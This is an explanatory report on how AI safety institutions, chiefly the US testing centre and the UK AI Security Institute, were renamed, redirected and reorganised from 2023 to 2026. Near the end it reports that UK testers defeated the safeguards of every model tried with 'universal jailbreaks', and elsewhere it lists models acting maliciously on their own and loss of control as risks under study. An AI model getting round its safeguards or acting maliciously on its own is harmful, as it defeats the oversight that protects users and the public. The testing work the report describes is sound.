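# Preserving or rebuilding AI safety institutions after regulatory capture or a change of leadership

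## AI safety institutions and how they lose their purpose

An AI safety institution is an organisation, or part of one, whose job is to assess how dangerous advanced AI systems are and act on the findings. Some belong to governments and some to the companies that build the systems. Most are new. Britain and the United States both founded their testing bodies in 2023. Since then, presidents, ministers and company boards have renamed several of these institutions, redirected others, put new people in charge and broken some up. People who want the original work to continue have to decide which parts to keep, which to move to another body and which to rebuild. That decision depends on what has gone wrong, and words such as "captured" or "gutted" are used for several different problems.

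### Three kinds of institution

Government testing bodies employ scientists who examine AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before a company releases the model. The best-known examples are the UK AI Security Institute and a US Commerce Department centre that began as the AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice.

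*Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Araujo, Fort and Guest, describes the first AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan as unable to order a pause or impose a penalty. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that the British institute cannot demand information, require a change to a model or block a release, and that companies can stop cooperating with it whenever they like.

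Such a body can still matter a good deal while companies choose to give it access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

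Regulators with legal powers can act without a company's consent. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices that contain AI, can recall a device, require new labelling or withdraw permission to sell it. The European Union's AI Office has comparable authority over general-purpose models. It can supervise models already on the market and impose fines. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them by attacking them. However, the Act does not require an outsider to do the testing.

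Few AI evaluation bodies have the power to act on their findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's had this power.

A government may hold powers that its testing body lacks, so the body's weakness is little guide to what the rest of the state can do. In June 2026 a US directive restricted foreign nationals' access to an Anthropic model, and the company suspended the model for all customers to comply, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. This came ten days after the White House published an order describing a voluntary testing scheme.

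The safety institutions inside companies are safety teams and oversight boards. A safety team consists of employees who test the company's models and study how to make them safer. They can recommend delaying a release, but they can impose a delay only if management has given them that authority, and management can take it back. An oversight board is a committee of directors, or a separate group of trustees, that oversees management. It can delay a release or choose directors if the company's governing documents give it that power. Neither has authority over rival companies.

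Outsiders also find it hard to check what these internal bodies do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have picked. Rost points out that the break-up of a safety team at OpenAI in 2024 triggered no outside process.

### Five things under one name

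When people say that an institution has survived or died, they may be talking about any of five things:

- The body is the organisation itself, with its name, its legal form and its place in a department or company.
- Its functions are the single jobs it does, such as testing a model before release or collecting reports of accidents. Another body could in principle do each of them.
- Its powers are what it can legally make others do.
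- Its people are the head, the technical staff and whoever else knows how the work goes.
- Its records and access agreements are the test results, the test materials and the arrangements under which companies let it see their models.

An invented case shows that keeping a safety institution open is different from keeping its work going. A government has a Model Testing Office, where thirty scientists test new models under agreements with four companies. A new minister keeps the name, building and budget, but lets the agreements lapse and has the scientists write brochures for exporters, so the Office no longer tests anything. In a neighbouring country, the minister closes an identical office but moves its scientists, files and four agreements to a public health laboratory, where the same people test the next model a month later in the same way.

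In practice, reorganisations affect different combinations of the five parts. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office's programmes, purchasing and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, so by that account little changed except the name. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to take three senior officials out of the US testing centre, which would change its staff but not its name.

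An institute can also have technical skill without the power to act on its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, credits the UK Institute with world-class technical capacity but finds it dependent on voluntary cooperation and cut off from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). An institute's records and tools may outlast everything else. The UK Institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Rost expects the software to survive changes to the Institute. He considers this only partial protection, because people who use the software don't gain the authority to act on the results.

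### Capture, political control, loss of mandate and change of leadership

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers the body that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Stigler's work to argue against new AI-specific laws. The mechanism is plausible whether or not one accepts that conclusion. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few large companies, while its cost is spread thinly across everyone else, so the companies have more reason to organise. Agencies that lack technical knowledge also turn to the industry for guidance.

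*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators can be captured without bribery. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural form of capture, in which an industry's ideas and values come to dominate. AI testing bodies are exposed to both bribery and cultural capture. They need good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, and *Signals in the Noise* warns that this closeness can reduce willingness to pursue tougher enforcement.

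Some writers define capture more loosely. *Brainrot* (2026), for instance, also applies the term to an overseer that serves other special interests. The narrower definition is more practical because it requires an accuser to point to something the industry did.

Political control occurs when the government of the day steers an overseer. It may be lawful, and it need not serve the industry. From outside, it can be hard to distinguish from regulatory capture. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a request that officials of the US testing centre report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre would soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The request is evidence of political control, but proving capture would require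 evidence that the industry played a part in it.

An institution's mandate is its task and its authority to carry out that task. An institution can lose all or part of either. Rost reports that ministers changed the UK Institute's task twice in fifteen months and left bias and discrimination out of it, while its security testing continued. A change of leadership is the arrival of a new head. It often comes before the other problems, but a new director may also change nothing.

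These problems need different remedies. A new director of a captured body still depends on the companies for models, information and perhaps a later job, so the remedy has to reduce that dependence, for example through a legal right to access the models. Replacing the whole body would achieve little if its successor depended on the companies in the same way.

Unwelcome political control is for voters, courts and legislatures to remedy. Calling every such case capture would let officials who lost a policy argument treat an elected government as an intruder. A legislature can give the institution a statutory basis, so that a president or minister alone cannot abolish it, or add removal protection, which means its head can be dismissed only for stated causes. If an institution has lost its mandate, someone with the authority to do so must restore the task or give it to a body that can still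 perform it. A change of leadership may need no repair, but it is a good time to secure the institution's records and check that its access agreements are still in force.

### Where authority comes from

How hard it is to damage or repair an institution depends largely on the kind of document it is based on. The times in the table are rough estimates and assume that the people involved want the change.

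| Source of authority | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the assent of a president or monarch | Months to years |
| Executive order | The president who signed it, or any later one | A day |
| Departmental discretion | The minister or secretary in charge, or a prime minister who reorganises departments | Days to weeks |
| Corporate charter | Normally the board and the shareholders together, plus anyone to whom the charter gives a veto | Weeks to months, or less where a few people hold the votes |
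| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | Months to renegotiate, though a new attorney general can neglect enforcement from the first day |
| Contract | Both parties, or one alone where the terms allow it to leave | The notice period, or the date of expiry |
| Company policy | The company's management or board | A day |

Statutes take a long time to pass or repeal. In June 2026, about three years after the US testing centre was founded, a US House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that November while a Republican remained president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any AI laws as uncertain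 as a result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed statutory access to models and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

A statute also protects only what its text covers. The Food and Drug Administration kept its legal powers when its staff was cut by about 15 percent, but Rost notes concern about whether it still has enough reviewers for the growing number of devices.

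Presidential orders can change AI policy quickly, but they cannot override statutes. In January 2025, President Trump used one to revoke his predecessor's orders setting federal AI safety requirements. In September 2026, he told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. That instruction did not change the wording of statutes passed by Congress.

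An order can also leave a gap that only a legislature is likely to fill. Trump's June 2026 order provided for voluntary government access to new models and stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced that November that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before release, for a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days.

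Among public sources of authority, departmental discretion protects an institution least. A minister set up the UK Institute without an act of Parliament, so another ministerial decision could close it.

If a company makes an agreement with a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, someone outside the company can enforce it in court. But most attorneys general are elected, and the office can change hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Democrats won five new attorney general offices in that month's elections. A company's own policy has no outside enforcer. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments. Rost points out that no external body could object or demand reasons.

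An institution usually relies on several of these sources at once. A testing body may depend on a minister for its existence, a legislature for its budget and contracts for its access to models. Losing the weakest of these can be enough to stop its work.

### Keep, amend, move, split or replace

Reformers have five options, and they can choose separately for each function.

Keeping a function means leaving it with its current body on its current terms. This may still take work, such as filling vacant posts or renewing an agreement before it expires.

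Amending an institution means changing its task, powers or rules while keeping the body itself, which can strengthen or weaken it. A new law giving the UK Institute a right to see models would be an amendment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made one in May 2026 when it decided to drop "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that advises on measurement and standards. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reported that the agency turned the group towards innovation and adoption and promised to continue "some of its previous work".

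Moving a body or function means putting it under a different parent organisation, and splitting means dividing functions among several. Britain did both in July 2026. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* describes how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and divided its former department's other work among several departments. For example, the government's digital service went to the culture department and science went to the business department.

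Such changes use up money and can drive staff away even when every function is reassigned. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million at the start, with lost productivity costing far more. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Losing staff is serious for a testing body because so much of its ability lies in a few specialists.

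Replacing an institution, or reconstituting it, means closing or emptying it and setting up a successor with new rules, new staff or both. This is the most drastic option and the easiest to get wrong in the details. Unless the successor's founding law contains a savings provision, a clause that keeps existing rules, licences, contracts and proceedings in force, companies may be able to argue that their old obligations ended with the old body. Access agreements need the same care, because a company that agreed to open its models to one institution has not necessarily agreed to open them to the next.

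## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US testing centre has had three names and at least four heads since its founding in 2023. Officials have also rewritten its duties, halted its publications and brought White House staff into its management. They made these changes without closing the centre and without an act of Congress.

### Founding inside the standards agency

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed federal agencies to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Two days later, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that studies how to measure things, publishes its methods and helps industries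 agree on standards. The institute began as part of a respected scientific agency, but it had no power over companies because NIST is not a regulator.

The Commerce Department created the institute at its own discretion, partly to carry out work that the executive order had given to NIST. The institute could therefore outlast the order, but a later commerce secretary could change it as easily as the first had created it.

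The institute's original task was broad. The founding announcement called for guidelines and benchmarks on dangerous capabilities, and for tests in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also promised regulators technical guidance on transparency, privacy, discrimination by algorithms and the labelling of AI-generated content. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The dangers it listed for testing included help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and models that carry out malicious acts on their own.

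In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company.

### A revoked order and a new name

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the reporting requirement for developers and withdrew the order's instructions to NIST. The institute stayed open. Neither it nor its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the order.

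The centre lost staff, including its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025. News outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. That figure was for the whole agency, so it doesn't show how many people the centre lost. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says the centre has "experienced departures" but doesn't give a number.

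In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The duties he then listed departed less from the institute's earlier work than this language suggests.

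| Duty | As announced in 2023 and 2024 | In the June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts by models on their own | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", in unclassified evaluations |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to private evaluators as well as developers |
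| Contact with industry | The government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
| Guidelines and standards | Guidance on safety, some of it for regulators to use | Guidance on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Discrimination, privacy and content labelling | Included | Absent |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a headline duty | Capabilities, adoption abroad, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
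| Work with other agencies | A joint task force on national security testing | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| International work | Shared research with similar institutes abroad | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and securing US dominance of standards |

The core of the testing work survived. A scientist who had been checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could continue under the new list, with the same kind of voluntary access. The largest losses were in advice to regulators and in work that had little to do with weapons or hacking, such as work on discrimination and privacy.

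The word "demonstrable" could narrow the testing further. Testers often look for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, and a strict manager could use the word to refuse such work, though a lenient one could argue that testing is how risks get demonstrated. The statement introduces its three examples with "such as", so it doesn't forbid tests of how models behave when they act on their own, but it no longer lists them.

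The institute had worked with foreign governments on the science of testing, while the renamed centre was to defend American companies against those governments' rules. The two jobs can conflict, because a foreign institute may be slower to share its findings with an office instructed to argue against regulation based on them.

### Two directors in one spring

The centre changed heads twice in 2026. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the post within days. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reported that he was abruptly asked to resign and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company.

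It is reasonable to worry about a tester who recently worked for one of the companies he will test. Government ethics rules commonly address this by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer. But if the feud was the real motive, the removal had little to do with impartiality, and future candidates would learn that they could lose the job for having worked at an out-of-favour company. That would hurt recruitment, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models.

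Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over the same month. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start and said the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, AP reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

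Raman's appointment kept the centre under a scientific agency, but he also runs all of NIST. A permanent director could give the job full attention and would have more standing to resist instructions from outside the department.

### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would hand over new models before public release so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have given the centre access to models from five of the main American developers.

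The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page returned an error message on 11 May and that the link later led to the centre's own website. Reuters could not establish why. A month later, the *Journal* article reported that White House officials had told the centre to take the notice down while they finished an executive order on AI testing.

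Neither article reports that anyone cancelled the agreements, and deleting a web page or renaming an office does not by itself end what a department has signed. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still described the centre as having voluntary agreements with major developers. The agreements probably survived, but the public lost the simplest evidence of who had promised what. If one of the companies now withheld a model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had broken a promise.

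### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order also set up a second way for the government to see models early.

The route begins with classified tests, which officials were to design to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. They were also to decide how good it must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the government helps to choose. Morrison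 Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for designing this framework, which was to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The threshold also covers less than the centre's duties. Because it is based on cyber capabilities, a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below it, even though biosecurity is one of the three risks the centre is supposed to test for under the 2025 statement.

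The order left the centre's role unclear. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) among the agencies with tasks under the order. Davis Wright Tremaine expected that assessments under the order might build on the centre's existing evaluations. CNA reported in October that the centre played a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

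Other evidence suggests that the centre's role had shrunk. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memo the White House published the same week mentioned security officials in its passage on AI threats, but not the centre. Less than two years earlier, Biden's memorandum had made the same office the government's main contact for this work.

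Outsiders have had little chance to settle the matter. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

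### The halt in publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The account comes from unnamed people, who also told the *Journal* that the centre was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. AP found in November that publication had not resumed, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

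Publication mattered more to this centre than it would to a regulator, because public reports were its main way to put pressure on a company that ignored a problem. Reports also let other researchers check its methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, told AP that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier tests checked only whether an agent reached the right result, such as a correctly booked flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. A public centre could have helped develop and share a better method.

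Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker, and officials setting up a classified process may want to decide what is safe to release. But the order does not seem to require complete silence. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, officials may share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The halt began as a temporary measure but was still in force three months after the August deadline for the framework. It also covered the centre's assessments in general, although officials could have withheld only the dangerous details.

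The dispute over the halt was not simply between government and industry. OpenAI lobbied for the centre and in June published a policy blueprint asking for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new products. The strongest documented pressure on the centre's public work thus came from security officials, which makes it harder to argue that the companies had captured the centre.

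### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme that uses advanced AI models to find weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure, such as banks and power networks, and coordinates the repairs. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* lists the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Defense Department as agencies that worked on it with the White House. The list does not include the testing centre or its parent department.

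Their absence follows from the June order. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the order required the Treasury to form such a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The article adds that Gold Eagle does not change the order's separate process for examining new models.

Gold Eagle therefore did not take over the centre's main job. Repairing a bank's software is different work from testing what a new model could do to it. But people who test a model's hacking skills learn which weaknesses it can exploit, and people who repair those weaknesses need to know what the next model will find. With the centre left out, this knowledge may pass between agencies more slowly, or the security agencies may develop their own testing skills and need the centre less.

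### The Super Intelligence Force

The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to have come from Trump's September 2026 instruction to write "super intelligence" in official documents. The 2025 name came with a new list of duties, but news reports mention no such list this time.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three officials who help him lead it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super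 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. None of these people works at the Commerce Department.

The force's stated task is to keep the United States ahead in the technology while protecting the interests of Americans, and to deal with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody knew what authority came with it. He did not know whether Clayton would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models. If Clayton does either, the force's work will overlap with the centre's.

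The force came five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by their own boards. By early December, companies had met government officials to discuss the next steps, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. The companies were to have internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of 2026. An independent committee would judge whether they were keeping to the accord, and they wanted it to meet by 31 January 2027.

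This arrangement gives the centre a competitor for part of its work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the AP article what role government testing would have if the largest companies were also setting up their own evaluations or hiring evaluators. One possible role is to check the auditors, since a company that pays for an audit can limit what the auditor sees or hire a different auditor next time. As a public body, the centre doesn't depend on the company for income, although it still depends on the company for access to the model.

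### The reporting line to the White House

The White House began helping to run the centre before the force existed. CNA, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier, which would be around April 2026, to help manage the centre. They were Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The planned transfer of three senior officials from the centre would formalise part of this arrangement, because they would report to the same two men.

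Two former government officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They requested anonymity to protect people still working there. The Information's account relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce official. Control had probably moved towards the White House, since both accounts suggest this and they have different sources. Neither account establishes how often staff report or whether anyone in the White House has changed a finding.

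Critics of the request worried about secrecy as well as softened findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The duties dropped in 2025 support part of his argument, because the centre had stopped promising work on privacy and discrimination well before anyone asked its staff to report to the White House.

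Supporters of closer ties to the president could point to the centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. That argument is reasonable for a testing body, because its results achieve little if they reach the right person only after a company has released the model.

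Both readings could prove correct, since the officials who move could gain influence while the office they leave loses its most experienced people. The centre was never legally independent. It answered to a commerce secretary under both presidents, and its independence consisted of working habits, such as a scientific chain of command and the freedom to publish. By November there was stronger evidence of lost independence than of the promised benefits. The centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent director, and the larger budget and greater prominence had not yet materialised.

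### What the missing statute made easy

Congress created NIST, but no law establishes the testing centre inside it. Lutnick could therefore rename the centre and replace its duties in a press release. The White House could have its director removed within days, and officials could order its reports stopped without having to publish or explain the order. Members of Congress could ask questions afterwards, but no law required the centre to issue the reports.

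A statute would have made some of these changes harder, depending on its provisions. If it had set out the centre's duties, Lutnick could not have dropped any of them alone. A law that only established the centre would not have made Burns's job safer or kept the reports coming, which would have required removal protection and a duty to publish. Access to models would have stayed voluntary unless the law obliged companies to provide it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent unit within NIST, and how well such a law protects it will depend on which of these provisions it contains.

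The same informality had let the Biden administration open the institute within days of the executive order, when legislation might have taken years. It may also have helped the centre survive the change of president, because a new administration that disliked the word "safety" could drop it and keep the testers without persuading Congress to rewrite a law.

### The functions in late 2026

The table covers the functions the centre held at its founding or gained in 2025. "Kept" means there is evidence that the work continues, though not necessarily as thoroughly as before.

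| Function | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Kept | Staff were still evaluating models in June 2026, and CNA reported in October that the centre had a role in the government's testing framework |
| Range of risks tested | Narrowed | The 2025 duties name cyber, biological and chemical risks and no longer name malicious acts by models on their own |
| Access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept | The working relationships dated from the Biden years and were still in place in June 2026 |
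| Access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Unknown | The Commerce Department removed the announcement within a week, with no report of a cancellation |
| Publishing assessments of models | Stopped | Officials ordered the halt in June 2026, and it was still in force in November |
| Guidelines and standards | Narrowed | The 2025 duties cover security and voluntary standards, without guidance for regulators on discrimination or privacy |
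| Evaluating foreign AI systems | Unknown | The centre gained this duty in 2025, but the halt in publication hides any recent results |
| Coordinating tests with other agencies | Kept | The work continued in June 2026, although Gold Eagle went to other agencies |
| Cooperation with institutes abroad | Narrowed | The 2025 duties put the defence of US companies and US standards first |

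## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing body in February 2025, a few months before the United States did the same. The British institute has since hired more people and continued to publish, while officials have stopped the US centre from publishing. Neither body has a statute of its own, so comparing them helps to show how much a change of name matters.

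### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of the most advanced models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become the AI Safety Institute. A week later, the technology secretary described the change to a House of Lords committee as a move to a more permanent structure (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

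The change also split the taskforce's functions. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took over safety research and testing. The technology department remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability. The testers therefore worked for a department that had to promote AI, although they didn't have to promote it themselves.

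*How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) lists the institute's three original functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. About eight months after the taskforce started work, the institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing. It had also recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on AI's effects on society.

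Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute the Conservatives had founded. The institute continued its testing, including joint tests with the US centre that year. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) recalls.

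### What the renaming changed

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government wrote in a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the 2023 goal of exploring all the risks, which included social harms such as bias.

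The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of advanced models, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

The institute's remit still included research on cyberattacks, on chemical and biological weapons, and on the danger that people could lose control of AI, although the name "security" might suggest only threats from criminals and hostile states. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* lists loss of control among the questions the scientists wanted to answer. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government again warned that risks could come from the models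 themselves as well as from people misusing them. By contrast, the US centre's new duties no longer mentioned models that act maliciously on their own.

The institute's mission statement has also changed. As the AI Safety Institute, it aimed to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It now aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. The new wording is no narrower than the old, so bias is the only subject clearly removed from the remit.

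### The criticism and the government's reply

Critics objected to the institute's new partners and to what it had lost. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that weaknesses in the models could endanger national security if the state relied on them. A testing body with close military partners may also find it harder to tell them that a system isn't safe enough to use.

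The February press release also gave critics reason to worry about the industry's influence. In it, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and science. A separate unit had arranged the deal, but the same department was now both testing Anthropic's models for dangers and seeking the company's help with economic growth. Ministers also expected the institute to speed up the adoption of AI and raise public confidence in it, which gave the institute a reason to play down alarming results.

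Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. In Munich, Kyle argued that the institute's staff were scientists and that politicians should decide what counts as bias. A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing equality and data protection laws apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

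Kyle's argument about scientists is only partly convincing. Scientists can measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently without deciding whether the difference is fair. Equality regulators need these measurements, and an institute that sees models before release is better placed than most public bodies to make them. Kyle's promise that the work would continue is easier to check, because the institute has published a lot since.

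### Publications since the renaming

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary by the technology department (DSIT), models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025. The institute could make this comparison only because its staff tested models both before and after it was renamed.

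The report also covered the safeguards companies build into their models. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but doing so was getting harder. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, took them minutes in one generation of models and several hours in the next. These findings were unwelcome news for the whole industry, but they didn't single out a company.

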